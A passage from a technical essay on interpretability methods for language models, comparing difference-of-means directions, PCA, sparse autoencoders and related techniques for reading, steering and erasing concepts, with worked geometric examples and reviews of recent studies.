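The method also needs little compute, with one pass over each prompt and no training, and its results are fairly stable. Henry estimated directions for 17 concepts, such as sentiment and causation, from about 250 contrastive pairs each. Directions from two halves of the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 in seven models. Ablating the direction reduced the separation between positive and negative examples at the model's last layer by 66 percent on average, against 0.07 percent for random directions. (These averages leave out 21 combinations of model and concept, mostly in the GPT-2 family, where ablation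 did not reduce the separation.) About a third of the separation remained, so the direction does not fully capture how the model represents the concept, and Henry does not claim that it does. The direction also changes from layer to layer, so researchers have to estimate it separately at each one.

### A guarantee for the worst case

In 2023, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI gave a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference. Suppose a researcher has labeled statements as true or false, but some labels are wrong, or the model uses a related concept such as what people commonly believe. Belrose assumes that the model computes its concept linearly from an activation x, as η(x) = β·x + α, and that the researcher does not know β. The readout η only has to predict the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would.

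Let δ be the difference of means under the researcher's labels. The first step is to show that β·δ > 0. If it were not, the readout would be no higher, on average, for positive examples than for negative ones. Now replace each example's readout with the average for its class. If the measure of error is convex, as the usual ones are, this cannot increase the error. Next, replace both class averages with the overall average. This can only raise the readout for positive examples and lower it for negative ones, so again the error cannot increase. The prediction is now a constant, so the original readout was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption. Belrose also proves the converse: any β with β·δ > 0 gives a readout that beats a constant guess, once it is suitably scaled and shifted.

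The second step concerns steering, where adding a vector u to an activation changes the readout by β·u. The researcher wants this change to be positive but knows only that β·δ > 0, so β may have a component of any size perpendicular to δ. If u tilts away from δ at all, some possible β has a perpendicular component large enough to make β·u negative, so only a vector along δ is certain to increase the readout.

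The two-dimensional example from earlier shows how this can happen. The mean difference was (3, 0), and when stronger examples also tended to be more formal, the top principal component tilted about 13 degrees toward formality. A readout with β = (1, −5) is consistent with the theorem, since β·δ = 3. But steering toward the concept with a step of length one along the tilted component would lower this readout by about 0.2, while the same step along the mean difference would raise it by 1.

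The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, so the effect can be arbitrarily small. A researcher who knew β would do better to push along β itself. The worst case is odd, because a readout that weighs formality five times as heavily as the concept would be a poor predictor. A method that protects against it may do less well with the readouts that models actually have. Later layers are also nonlinear, so the argument holds at best for small steps.

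The first step also implies a way to erase a concept. If an edit makes the two class averages equal, δ is zero, so no β can satisfy β·δ > 0 and no linear readout beats a constant guess. A follow-up post by EleutherAI extends the optimality result from steering to erasure.

All of this applies to the true class averages, but researchers have only estimates of them. In GPT-2, Henry found that removing the estimated direction cut a trained classifier's score on held-out examples from 0.995 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the score stayed at about 0.95. Henry's explanation is that 250 pairs were too few to estimate the direction well in that model.

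### Why averaging needs fewer examples than PCA

Suppose each pair's difference is the true mean difference μ plus noise that is independent across pairs and equally strong in every direction. Let d be the number of dimensions, n the number of pairs and g = d/n. Let L be the squared length of μ divided by the noise variance per dimension.

Averaging leaves μ intact and divides the noise variance in each dimension by n. Summed over d dimensions, the remaining noise has a squared length of about d/n, or g, in the same units in which μ has a squared length of L. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this noise is nearly perpendicular to μ. By Pythagoras, the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is therefore

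cos² = L / (L + g)

For PCA, statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model, in which data vary equally in all directions except one, where a signal adds variance. With uncentered PCA, or PCA after sign flips, the squared cosine for the top component is approximately

cos² = L / (L + g) × (1 − g/L²)

as long as L is greater than the square root of g. Below that threshold the top component carries no signal, as *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) sets out in equivalent notation.

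PCA incurs the extra penalty because it works with squares. Random errors cancel in an average because they are equally likely to point either way, but their squares only add up. With many dimensions and few pairs, some direction will have a large average square by chance. When g is 16, noise alone produces a direction whose average square is about 25 times the noise variance per dimension. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains the threshold as the point where the largest value from noise alone is about as large as the top value in the data, so PCA loses the signal. It adds that a dataset of fixed size has no sharp cutoff, only a growing probability that the top component has little to do with the signal.

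For activations with 4,096 dimensions, 256 pairs and L = 8, g is 16. The squared cosine for the mean is then 8/24, so the cosine is about 0.58. For the top component, the squared cosine is multiplied by an extra factor of 1 − 16/64 = 0.75, so the cosine is 0.50. The table shows how these values change with the number of pairs.

| Pairs | g | Cosine with the true direction, mean | Cosine with the true direction, top component |
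|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A direction can be a good detector even when it is a poor estimate of the true direction. With 256 pairs, the estimated mean lies about 55 degrees from the true direction, and the top component about 60 degrees. Under the same assumptions, scoring along the mean would still identify the positive member of a new pair about 95 percent of the time, and scoring along the top component about 92 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for the true direction.

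Noise in real activations is uneven. *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors* (2024) analyzes a generalized spiked model that relaxes the assumption of equal noise. Uneven noise affects PCA more than it affects the mean. The error in the mean depends mainly on the total noise and shrinks as pairs are added. But if one unrelated property varies strongly enough, the top component will follow that property no matter how many pairs there are, as it followed formality in the earlier example.

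Henry's data can be used to check the formula for the mean. If two halves of a dataset give independent estimates, their cosine similarity should be L/(L + g), or 1/(1 + c/n) with c = d/L. Henry fitted this curve and found a typical c of about 49 for Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 for GPT-2, so Gemma needs about 15 times as many pairs for an equally stable direction. According to Henry, the differences between paired activations are spread over many more axes in Gemma than in other models.

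### How the methods compare on real models

Henry also compared the difference of means with uncentered PCA across 102 combinations of six models and 17 concepts. Both methods used the same layer and training pairs, and Henry scored them on held-out examples by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference of means scored 0.0071 higher on average and was better in all six models, but the gap was small enough to count as practical equivalence under a rule Henry had set in advance.

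The gap stayed about the same from 10 to 200 training pairs, which suggests that sampling noise did not cause it. The formulas above support this. A similarity of 0.97 between directions from two sets of 125 pairs implies that L is above 500 in models of this width, and with a signal that strong, PCA adds negligible sampling error compared with averaging, even with 10 pairs. The small-sample advantage of averaging should matter mainly for concepts with a weak signal. The gap more likely comes from uneven variation across pairs, which biases the top component.

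Henry found that the gap was close to zero where the two directions nearly coincided and grew as they diverged, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The size of the gap where they diverged most is less certain. Henry reports a gap of 0.139 for the 26 of 204 measurements with cosine similarity below 0.90, but those 26 alone would bring the overall average to about 0.018, well above the reported average.

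Supervised learning, which fits a direction to predict the labels, does better than both methods. In the same 102 combinations, logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.998, against 0.965 for the difference of means. Most of the gain came from a minority of cases. Logistic regression added 0.002 where the difference of means already scored at least 0.99, and 0.119 where it scored below 0.95. The difference of means failed mostly on a few concepts, including causation and authorization. The activations contained the information for these concepts, but the line between the two averages did not capture it.

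A third method, linear discriminant analysis, corrects the difference of means for how activations vary within each class, giving less weight to directions that are noisy for other reasons. It scored 0.997, almost the same as logistic regression, so the lack of this correction seems to explain nearly all of the gap between the difference of means and logistic regression.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared methods for both steering and detection in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, the later title of a study described in UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. Their preferred method trains a recursive feature machine (RFM), a nonlinear predictor, to recognize a concept from labeled activations. They then measure how its predictions change as the activations change, collect these sensitivities in a matrix,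 and use the leading eigenvector as the steering direction. PCA also takes a leading eigenvector, but from a matrix that records how the activations vary rather than what predicts the label.

In one test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to translate programs from Python to JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. RFM and the two regression methods did better than the difference of means, and PCA did not produce a single valid translation. When the target was Mandarin, German or Spanish, all the methods succeeded with similar ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the PCA method of Zou and colleagues scored 0.16 to 0.32 at detecting toxic messages across three models, while RFM scored 0.57 to 0.69. Their scores for truthfulness were much closer. The value of supervision seems to depend heavily on the task.

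Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that directions learned for detection can also steer a model. English and Chinese text are easy to tell apart, but the direction that separates them won't necessarily turn one into the other. On the pragmatic view, researchers therefore have to test a direction separately for each use.

The token from which a steering vector is taken can matter as much as the method used to compute it. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reused 512 concepts from that study, including fears, moods and personas. With RFM vectors from one fixed token near the end of the prompt, they could steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 49 percent of the concepts. When they instead chose the token at each layer by its attention to the words that introduced the concept, the figure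 rose to 78 percent. For fears, moving from one formatting marker to another a few tokens earlier raised success from about 10 percent to 75 percent, but for moods the same move lowered it from 99 percent to about 73 percent. Choosing a better token brought similar gains for PCA, the difference of means and the regression methods. So a model may still represent a concept when a steering vector for it fails, and a ranking of methods based on one token may not hold for another.

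### What an average merges

The main cost of averaging is that it combines every property that differs systematically between the two sets of prompts. If each property adds its own vector to the activation, the mean difference is

μ = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

where fₖ is the direction for one property and aₖ is how much that property differs, on average, between the sets. Accidental differences cancel out as the number of pairs grows, but systematic ones remain. Suppose the positive prompts are also slightly more formal, so that the sets differ by 3 along the concept's direction and by 1 along a perpendicular direction for formality. The mean then points about 18 degrees away from the concept, and more pairs only determine this wrong direction more precisely. Nothing in the vector itself reveals that it has two parts.

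The theorem from EleutherAI implies the same limitation. It guarantees that adding the difference of means increases every linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant guess. If the true statements in a dataset are also more widely believed, that includes a readout for popular belief as well as one for truth. Researchers can therefore use the method safely when they are unsure which concept the model uses, but for the same reason they can't use it to identify that concept. The same problem arises with refusal, because the prompts a model refuses are usually also more harmful than the ones it answers.

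A direction can separate the examples well and still capture the wrong contrast. Henry reports that human raters checked a sample of the contrastive pairs and found that for three of the 17 concepts, many negative examples expressed the opposite of the concept instead of its absence. None of the ten moral pairs they checked passed, because the negatives were morally bad instead of neutral. The resulting direction was stable and separated the examples well, but it ran from bad to good instead of from neutral to good, as the researcher had intended. An automatic test would not have caught this, since opposites are easy to separate.

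Instructions in the prompt create further differences. Davarmanesh and colleagues began their positive prompts with an extra sentence, such as an instruction to play someone with a particular fear, which pushed every later token to a later position. They suspect this shift explains why choosing the token with the largest activation difference worked less well than choosing by attention.

The instruction also affects some prompts more than others. Telling a model to be afraid of snakes should change its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but perhaps not to a question about the color of the sky. If the instruction affects only half the prompts, the average contains half as much of the concept but still all of the shift in position. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no labels with how strongly each token attends to the instruction, and fit a predictor to those values.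 Together with their choice of token, this let them steer toward more than 90 percent of the concepts.

Merging several features into one vector may be harmless for someone who only needs a handle. A monitor for toxic messages can rely on insults and angry punctuation together, as long as they keep occurring together. It will fail on messages that contain one without the other, and a researcher who steers with the same vector may add punctuation along with hostility. Balancing the two sets of prompts removes the differences that someone thought to check for, but it requires careful curation.

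*Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025) uses pairs that differ in several unknown concepts at once, such as social media posts and their replies, which are easy to collect. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences to separate the concepts, whereas on the pragmatic view they can stay mixed.

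## The view that the units must be found by sparsity or from the model's computation

Means and principal components both summarize how activations vary, and some researchers doubt that this variation can reveal a model's units. Those who favor sparse autoencoders argue that a model has far more features than its activation space has perpendicular directions. Others argue that no method can find the units a model uses from the activations of a single layer, because those activations don't contain enough information.

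### Three features in two dimensions

PCA can return at most d directions in a d-dimensional space, because no more than d directions can all be perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more than d features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in small networks.

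Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model has three features, with directions 120 degrees apart like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, since those features are inactive. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the correct values. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are active with strength 1, their vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are active. The arrangement therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

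PCA can't recover these directions. Suppose one feature is active at a time, the first in half of all cases and the other two in a quarter each. The first principal component lies along w₁. The second component must be perpendicular to w₁, so it is the vertical axis. This axis separates the second feature from the third but is 30 degrees from the line of each.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. A network without a ReLU never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. Larger spaces have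 far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The same experiments suggest when PCA might still work. Features that tended to occur together received nearly perpendicular directions, even in a network that was in superposition overall. A narrow dataset, such as one set of contrastive prompts, might activate only one such group of features, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA could then be justified. When the network had room for only one of two correlated features, it stored their principal component, so the component was the network's unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that important or frequently active features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones share directions. This would fit the earlier evidence that leading components are easier to interpret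 than smaller ones. But Elhage and colleagues warn that an account that holds only on narrow data can't support claims about a model's safety on all inputs.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If activations are sums of a few vectors from a long unknown list, the task is to find the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. In the version used by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder turns an activation x into a list of entries f, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

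f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vectors d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary, and each is a candidate feature direction. The matrix W and the constants b and c are also learned. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalizes large entries, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length because the network could otherwise shrink the entries by making the vectors longer. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a layer with only 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, describes the same approach on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

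In the triangle example, the activation (1, 0) equals both w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, because the three vectors sum to zero. The entries total 1 in the first sum and 4 in the second, so training with the penalty favors the first. The penalty also favors the right dictionary, because rebuilding w₂ takes entries totaling only 1 if the dictionary contains w₂, but about 1.37 if it contains the horizontal and vertical axes instead.

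*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites theory and experiments in which a sparsity penalty recovers the features that generated the data. These results are the main reason to expect dictionary entries to match a model's features. That expectation depends on activations being sparse sums of fixed directions, which nobody can check directly in a language model.

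An entry's effect on the model's output also provides independent evidence about the entry, because SAE training uses only the activations. Cunningham and colleagues found an entry that was active almost exclusively on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activations, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell the most, and "s" is what usually follows the apostrophe in words such as "let's". The entry's effect on the output matched the text that activated it, which a list of associated words cannot show.

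Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they found similar features in different models. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method, an SAE whose encoder is about as simple as a layer of the model, because a more powerful algorithm might recover information from the activations that the model can't access.

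### Four ways that activations can mislead

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) turns that worry into a general objection. It distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A method that uses only one layer's activations is likely to find features of the activations. The post mostly uses SAEs as its example, but the argument applies equally to PCA.

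Activations carry structure from the data that the model never uses. For example, a model might receive two numbers, x and y, and treat them as unrelated, although in the data they always fall on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, but nothing in the model depends on it. PCA can pick up this kind of structure. If the inputs are height and weight, on comparable scales, the first component will be something like overall size, even if the model never combines the two.

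A dictionary can also divide real structure differently from how the model does. Suppose activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 entries might assign each one to a short stretch of the curve, while the model's later layers use 100 directions, widely spaced in most places and closely spaced where precision matters. Both dictionaries are sparse and describe the curve well, but only the later layers show where the model needs precision. Apollo Research found SAE dictionary entries in GPT-2 that divide up the curve encoding a token's position in the text.

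The third problem is that an SAE can learn combinations of the features a model uses instead of the features themselves. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use color and shape separately. An SAE with four entries will learn one for each kind of object, such as "red square", because then only one entry is active at a time instead of two. Apollo Research doesn't claim that this always happens. If k colors and k shapes were active at once, the combined dictionary would need k² active entries and the separate one 2k, so with three of each, sparsity would favor the separate features (6 entries against 9). But the model doesn't have to use whichever description is sparser. PCA could do better than an SAE on the four objects, because if color and shape vary independently along perpendicular directions, one more strongly than the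 other, they are the two principal components.

Finally, computing a function can leave artifacts in the activations. For example, a layer of ten neurons can approximate x² if each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) and the next layer adds the ten results with fixed weights. Only the direction given by those weights affects the output. But the activations also move through other directions as x changes, and PCA or an SAE will return several of them, probably without the one that affects the output. A researcher could find that direction from the output weights in this small network, but not in a large layer that computes 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons, because the functions overlap. The spurious directions might even look interpretable, since each tends to be active when its function is in use.

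Apollo Research suggests giving the methods more information, such as activations from several layers, gradients (which measure how later quantities respond to small changes in an activation) or the weights. One reader showed that for x², every gradient of the output is a multiple of the direction that matters, so PCA on the gradients finds that direction exactly. The recursive feature machine of Beaglehole and colleagues also uses gradients, but those of a separately trained predictor instead of the model's own later layers. Franco and colleagues' decomposition of attention heads uses the weights. Apollo Research doubts that any public method yet handles all four problems.

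### Replies to the objection

Several readers replied that interventions can separate structure in the data from structure in the model. If steering along the curve in the first example doesn't change the output, the curve is structure in the data rather than the model. Such tests would also let researchers compare methods and improve them. Apollo Research accepts that interventions give some evidence of a direction's causal role, but asks how interventions could distinguish a true feature from a direction that is merely close to it. This is a good objection to claims of uniqueness, but it matters much less to someone who wants to rule out directions with no effect.

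Another reader questioned whether a researcher needs the model's own division. The reader argued that knowing a model represents red squares is useful even if it handles color and shape separately, and that looking at what "red square" and "red circle" do downstream would reveal the role of "red". On this view, interpretability is a kind of translation, which can be good even if it divides things differently from the original. Apollo Research answered that the same defense would cover the raw neurons, which describe the activations with no reconstruction error. But neurons are hard for people to interpret, and the reader was defending descriptions that people can understand. Whether a researcher needs the model's own division depends on the purpose. A readable dictionary may be enough to learn what information a model has, but predicting what the model will do in a new situation requires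 knowing which variables it computes with.

Weights are also not enough on their own. Another commenter noted that even someone who knew everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B couldn't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. That information has to come from data. Apollo Research agreed in the discussion that its examples are not conclusive, and the strongest conclusion they support is that activations need to be supplemented.

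### Reading a feature and changing it

Even with the right features, a researcher may need two directions for each. Suppose two features have directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation is the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the features' strengths. With strengths of 2 and 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8).

Adding v₁ raises the first feature and leaves the second alone. But v₁ is a poor way to read the first feature, because its dot product with the activation is 2.6, and the extra 0.6 comes from the second feature. An accurate reading requires a vector perpendicular to v₂, such as r₁ = (1, −0.75), which gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. But r₁ is a poor way to steer, because adding it raises the first feature's strength by about 1.56 and lowers the second's by about 0.94. The reading and steering directions are the same only if the features are perpendicular.

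Whether v₁ or r₁ is the reading direction depends on how the model defines a feature's value. If later layers measure each feature by the dot product with its own vector, then v₁ is the reading direction, and adding r₁ changes only the first measurement. In superposition, an exact reading direction may not exist. In the triangle, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃, so a linear reading of the first feature always picks up some interference.

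An SAE can learn both the direction that detects a feature, as a row of its encoder, and the direction that defines it, as a decoder vector. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two directions to be the same, partly because they expected them to be similar, while Bricken and colleagues let them differ.

This distinction may explain part of the gap that Henry found between detection methods. If two sets of prompts differ on average only in the first feature, their difference of means points along v₁. If the variation within each set comes from the two features, linear discriminant analysis turns v₁ into r₁. The direction r₁ should detect better than v₁, as in Henry's comparison, but it shouldn't steer better.

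In real models, a good description of when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is active is weak evidence of what changing the feature will do. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) measured how intervening on SAE features changed the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Features with clear descriptions sometimes had weak effects, or effects opposite to the intended ones, and few pushed the output in one consistent direction across prompts. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, had more structured effects than features tied to operations that depend on context.

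### Do models respond to contrastive directions as features?

Superposition suggests testing whether a direction is a feature by the model's response rather than a researcher's interpretation. Overlapping features constantly interfere with each other, so a model that computes with them has to suppress small disturbances in arbitrary directions while still responding to real features. Small changes to a model's activations do tend to have little effect, up to a point. If a direction is a feature, a smaller change along it than along an arbitrary direction should be enough to produce a response.

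*Finding features in Transformers* reports a first version of this test on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. The researchers computed difference-of-means vectors from 30 matched prompts per class, contrasting English with Mandarin, Python with Haskell, and male with female. They then rotated the activations of new prompts at an early layer, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer. The models responded to much smaller rotations toward the difference-of-means vectors than toward random ones, while SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones.

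The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated texts, which is a demanding comparison. Daniel (2024), in work on GPT-2 later published as *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, had shown that directions drawn evenly from the whole space have unusually little effect, because real activations vary mostly along some directions. Almost any other direction therefore has a large effect by comparison. SAE features had larger or smaller effects than random directions that matched the spread of real activations, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity.

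Sensitivity alone is still ambiguous. Rotating an English activation toward Mandarin eventually produces something like a Mandarin activation, so a large response is unsurprising even if no later layer uses that exact direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore asked whether a model responds more to two candidate directions than to mixtures of them. They perturbed activations from short snippets of web text and modeled the response as depending on

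w₁|s₁|ᵖ + w₂|s₂|ᵖ

where s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the perturbation along the two directions, and the weights allow for different sensitivities. If p is 2, the model treats mixtures just like the pure directions, once it has adjusted for those sensitivities. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger to produce the same response. A response with p = 2 also has at most d perpendicular axes of its own, so it can't single out the many features that superposition requires.

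The last column of the table shows how much larger an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would have to be, calculated from the average exponents for Gemma 2 9B.

| Directions | Average p | 95 percent interval | Extra size needed for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6 percent |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4 percent |
| Directions optimized for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3 percent |
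| Differences of unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1 percent |
| PCA of ordinary activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1 percent |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1 percent |

The effect is small but consistent. It held for difference-of-means vectors in six models and across different layers, texts and measures of response. The 33 vectors included ones for refusal, honesty and languages. The exponent p fell steadily to 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the vectors toward random directions. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The difference-of-means vectors may therefore be imperfect approximations of features to which the model responds even more selectively. SAE features also passed this test, although they had looked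 random in the earlier one. The two results are compatible because p compares directions with their own mixtures and does not measure how sensitive the model is to them overall.

A high exponent does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, some of the directions found by searching for the highest p didn't otherwise behave like features. The response might also have another cause, such as later layers tending to move unusual activations back toward the region where real ones lie. Even so, the result counts against the most modest view of a difference of means, that it is only a convenient tool.

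The PCA result is narrower because it covers only components computed from 10,000 snippets of ordinary text at an early layer, where the largest sources of variance may have nothing to do with a particular behavior. The experiment didn't test components like the ones Pan and colleagues or Lu and colleagues found.

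## Does being perpendicular make two directions separate?

The components that Pan and colleagues interpret are all perpendicular to one another because PCA and SVD return perpendicular directions for any data, even random numbers. Moving an activation along one component therefore leaves its values along the others unchanged, but this is not evidence that the components are separate features in the model.

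### Two features at 60 degrees

Suppose a model represents how harmful a request is along one direction and how fictional its framing is along another, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart:

f₁ = (0.87, 0.5), f₂ = (0.87, −0.5)

Let the strengths a₁ and a₂ vary independently across prompts, each with variance 1. The activation a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ then has coordinates 0.87(a₁ + a₂) and 0.5(a₁ − a₂). The sum and difference of two independent quantities with equal variance are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the two coordinate axes, with variances 1.5 and 0.5.

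The first component is a blend of the two features and the second is the difference between them, so neither matches a single feature. A researcher who looked at the prompts with the highest values on the first component would find requests that are both harmful and fictional, and might call it "jailbreak". The second would have blunt harmful requests at one end and harmless stories at the other, so they might call it "directness". Both labels fit the data, and the two components are perpendicular and uncorrelated. But adding one unit of the second component raises harmfulness by 1 and lowers fictional framing by 1, so steering with it changes both features. Collecting more prompts wouldn't separate the features, because the calculation already uses the true variances.

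When one feature has much more variance than the others, the first component can lie close to that feature's direction, but requiring the later components to be perpendicular to the first still distorts them. For example, if harmfulness has four times the variance of fictional framing, the first component lies 7 degrees from the harmfulness direction, while the second lies 37 degrees from the direction for fictional framing.

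### One feature with many perpendicular predictors

Perpendicular directions can also make one feature look like several. Suppose every harmful request has the activation (1, 1) and every harmless one has (−1, −1). There is a single feature, along (1, 1), but either coordinate alone perfectly predicts whether a request is harmful. The two axes carry the same information even though they are perpendicular.

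In a larger space, one feature can produce many such predictors. Suppose the averages of two groups lie 10 standard deviations on either side of their midpoint along the feature's direction, with equal Gaussian noise in every direction. Along any other direction, that distance is multiplied by the cosine between the direction and the feature. The squared cosines between a feature and a set of perpendicular directions can add up to at most 1, so 100 perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.1 with the feature. Along each of them, the averages lie 1 standard deviation from the midpoint, which is enough to classify 84 percent of examples correctly.

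| Perpendicular directions that share the feature equally | Cosine of each with the feature | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | over 99.9 percent |
| 25 | 0.2 | 98 percent |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84 percent |
| 400 | 0.05 | 69 percent |

Pan and colleagues use predictors of this kind in one argument. At each layer, they picked whichever of the first 100 components best predicted refusal. In early layers, this component came closer than the first component to matching the accuracy of the standard refusal direction, although all the components had cosine similarities near zero with that direction. They infer that the standard direction combines several safety features, and that refusal may occupy a subspace instead of a single direction. That may be right, but one feature spread thinly over many components would produce the same result.

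The cosines are also unlikely to be exactly zero if the refusal direction is the difference of means for the same prompts. By Belrose's theorem, a linear readout that does better than a constant guess can't be exactly perpendicular to the difference of means, but in thousands of dimensions the cosine between them can be small enough to look like zero.

Some researchers try to count a concept's dimensions by training a classifier, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what is left, until no classifier beats chance. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved that this count can change even when the concept stays the same. Let S be the concept and N an independent property with the same variance, and suppose the classifiers predict the sign of S. If the activation is (S, N), the first classifier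 uses the first axis, and removing that axis leaves only N, so the count is one.

The coordinates (S + N, N) carry the same information. The best classifier uses the direction (1, −1), because the first coordinate minus the second is S. Removing that direction leaves only the values along (1, 1), which are proportional to S + 2N. These still predict the sign of S about 65 percent of the time, so the count is two. Jin and colleagues found the same effect in trained classifiers that predicted an angle. When the coordinates kept the angle separate from the unrelated property, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 large-sample runs. When the coordinates mixed the two, it took at least two rounds in every run, at each of five degrees of mixing.

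*LEACE* (2023) showed that a perpendicular projection isn't generally the best way to erase a concept either. In the second version of the example, projecting out the difference of means turns (S + N, N) into (0, N), which removes S but also removes N from the first coordinate. A slanted projection can turn the activation into (N, N), which removes only S.

### Why most directions are nearly perpendicular

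Directions that researchers extract separately, for different concepts or by different methods, don't have to be perpendicular. But chance alone produces cosines near zero in a high-dimensional space, so a cosine near zero between two such directions is weak evidence that they are separate. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution and a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions.

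In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. More than 99 percent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.047 and 0.047, which puts them within three degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, though it looks negligible.

This baseline assumes that a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, but activations are spread much less evenly. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews evidence that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated sentences have similar vectors. In some large models, single dimensions reach values in the thousands and can dominate the cosine.

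Subtracting one activation from another removes any offset they share, but the differences may still vary far more in some directions than in others. If ten of 4,096 directions carry half the total variance, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.15 in size, nearly ten times what it would be if the variance were spread evenly. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated data. When all the vectors' entries were positive, the average cosine stayed clearly positive however many dimensions there were, and standardizing the data brought the cosines close to zero.

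A fairer baseline uses random directions with the same spread as real activations, as Daniel did in the work on GPT-2. Against that baseline, a cosine of 0.1 may be unremarkable, and a cosine very close to zero is somewhat more informative than it would be under the simple formula. This comparison applies only to directions that were free to overlap, which excludes two components from the same PCA because their cosine is always exactly zero.

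### Invented categories with the same geometry

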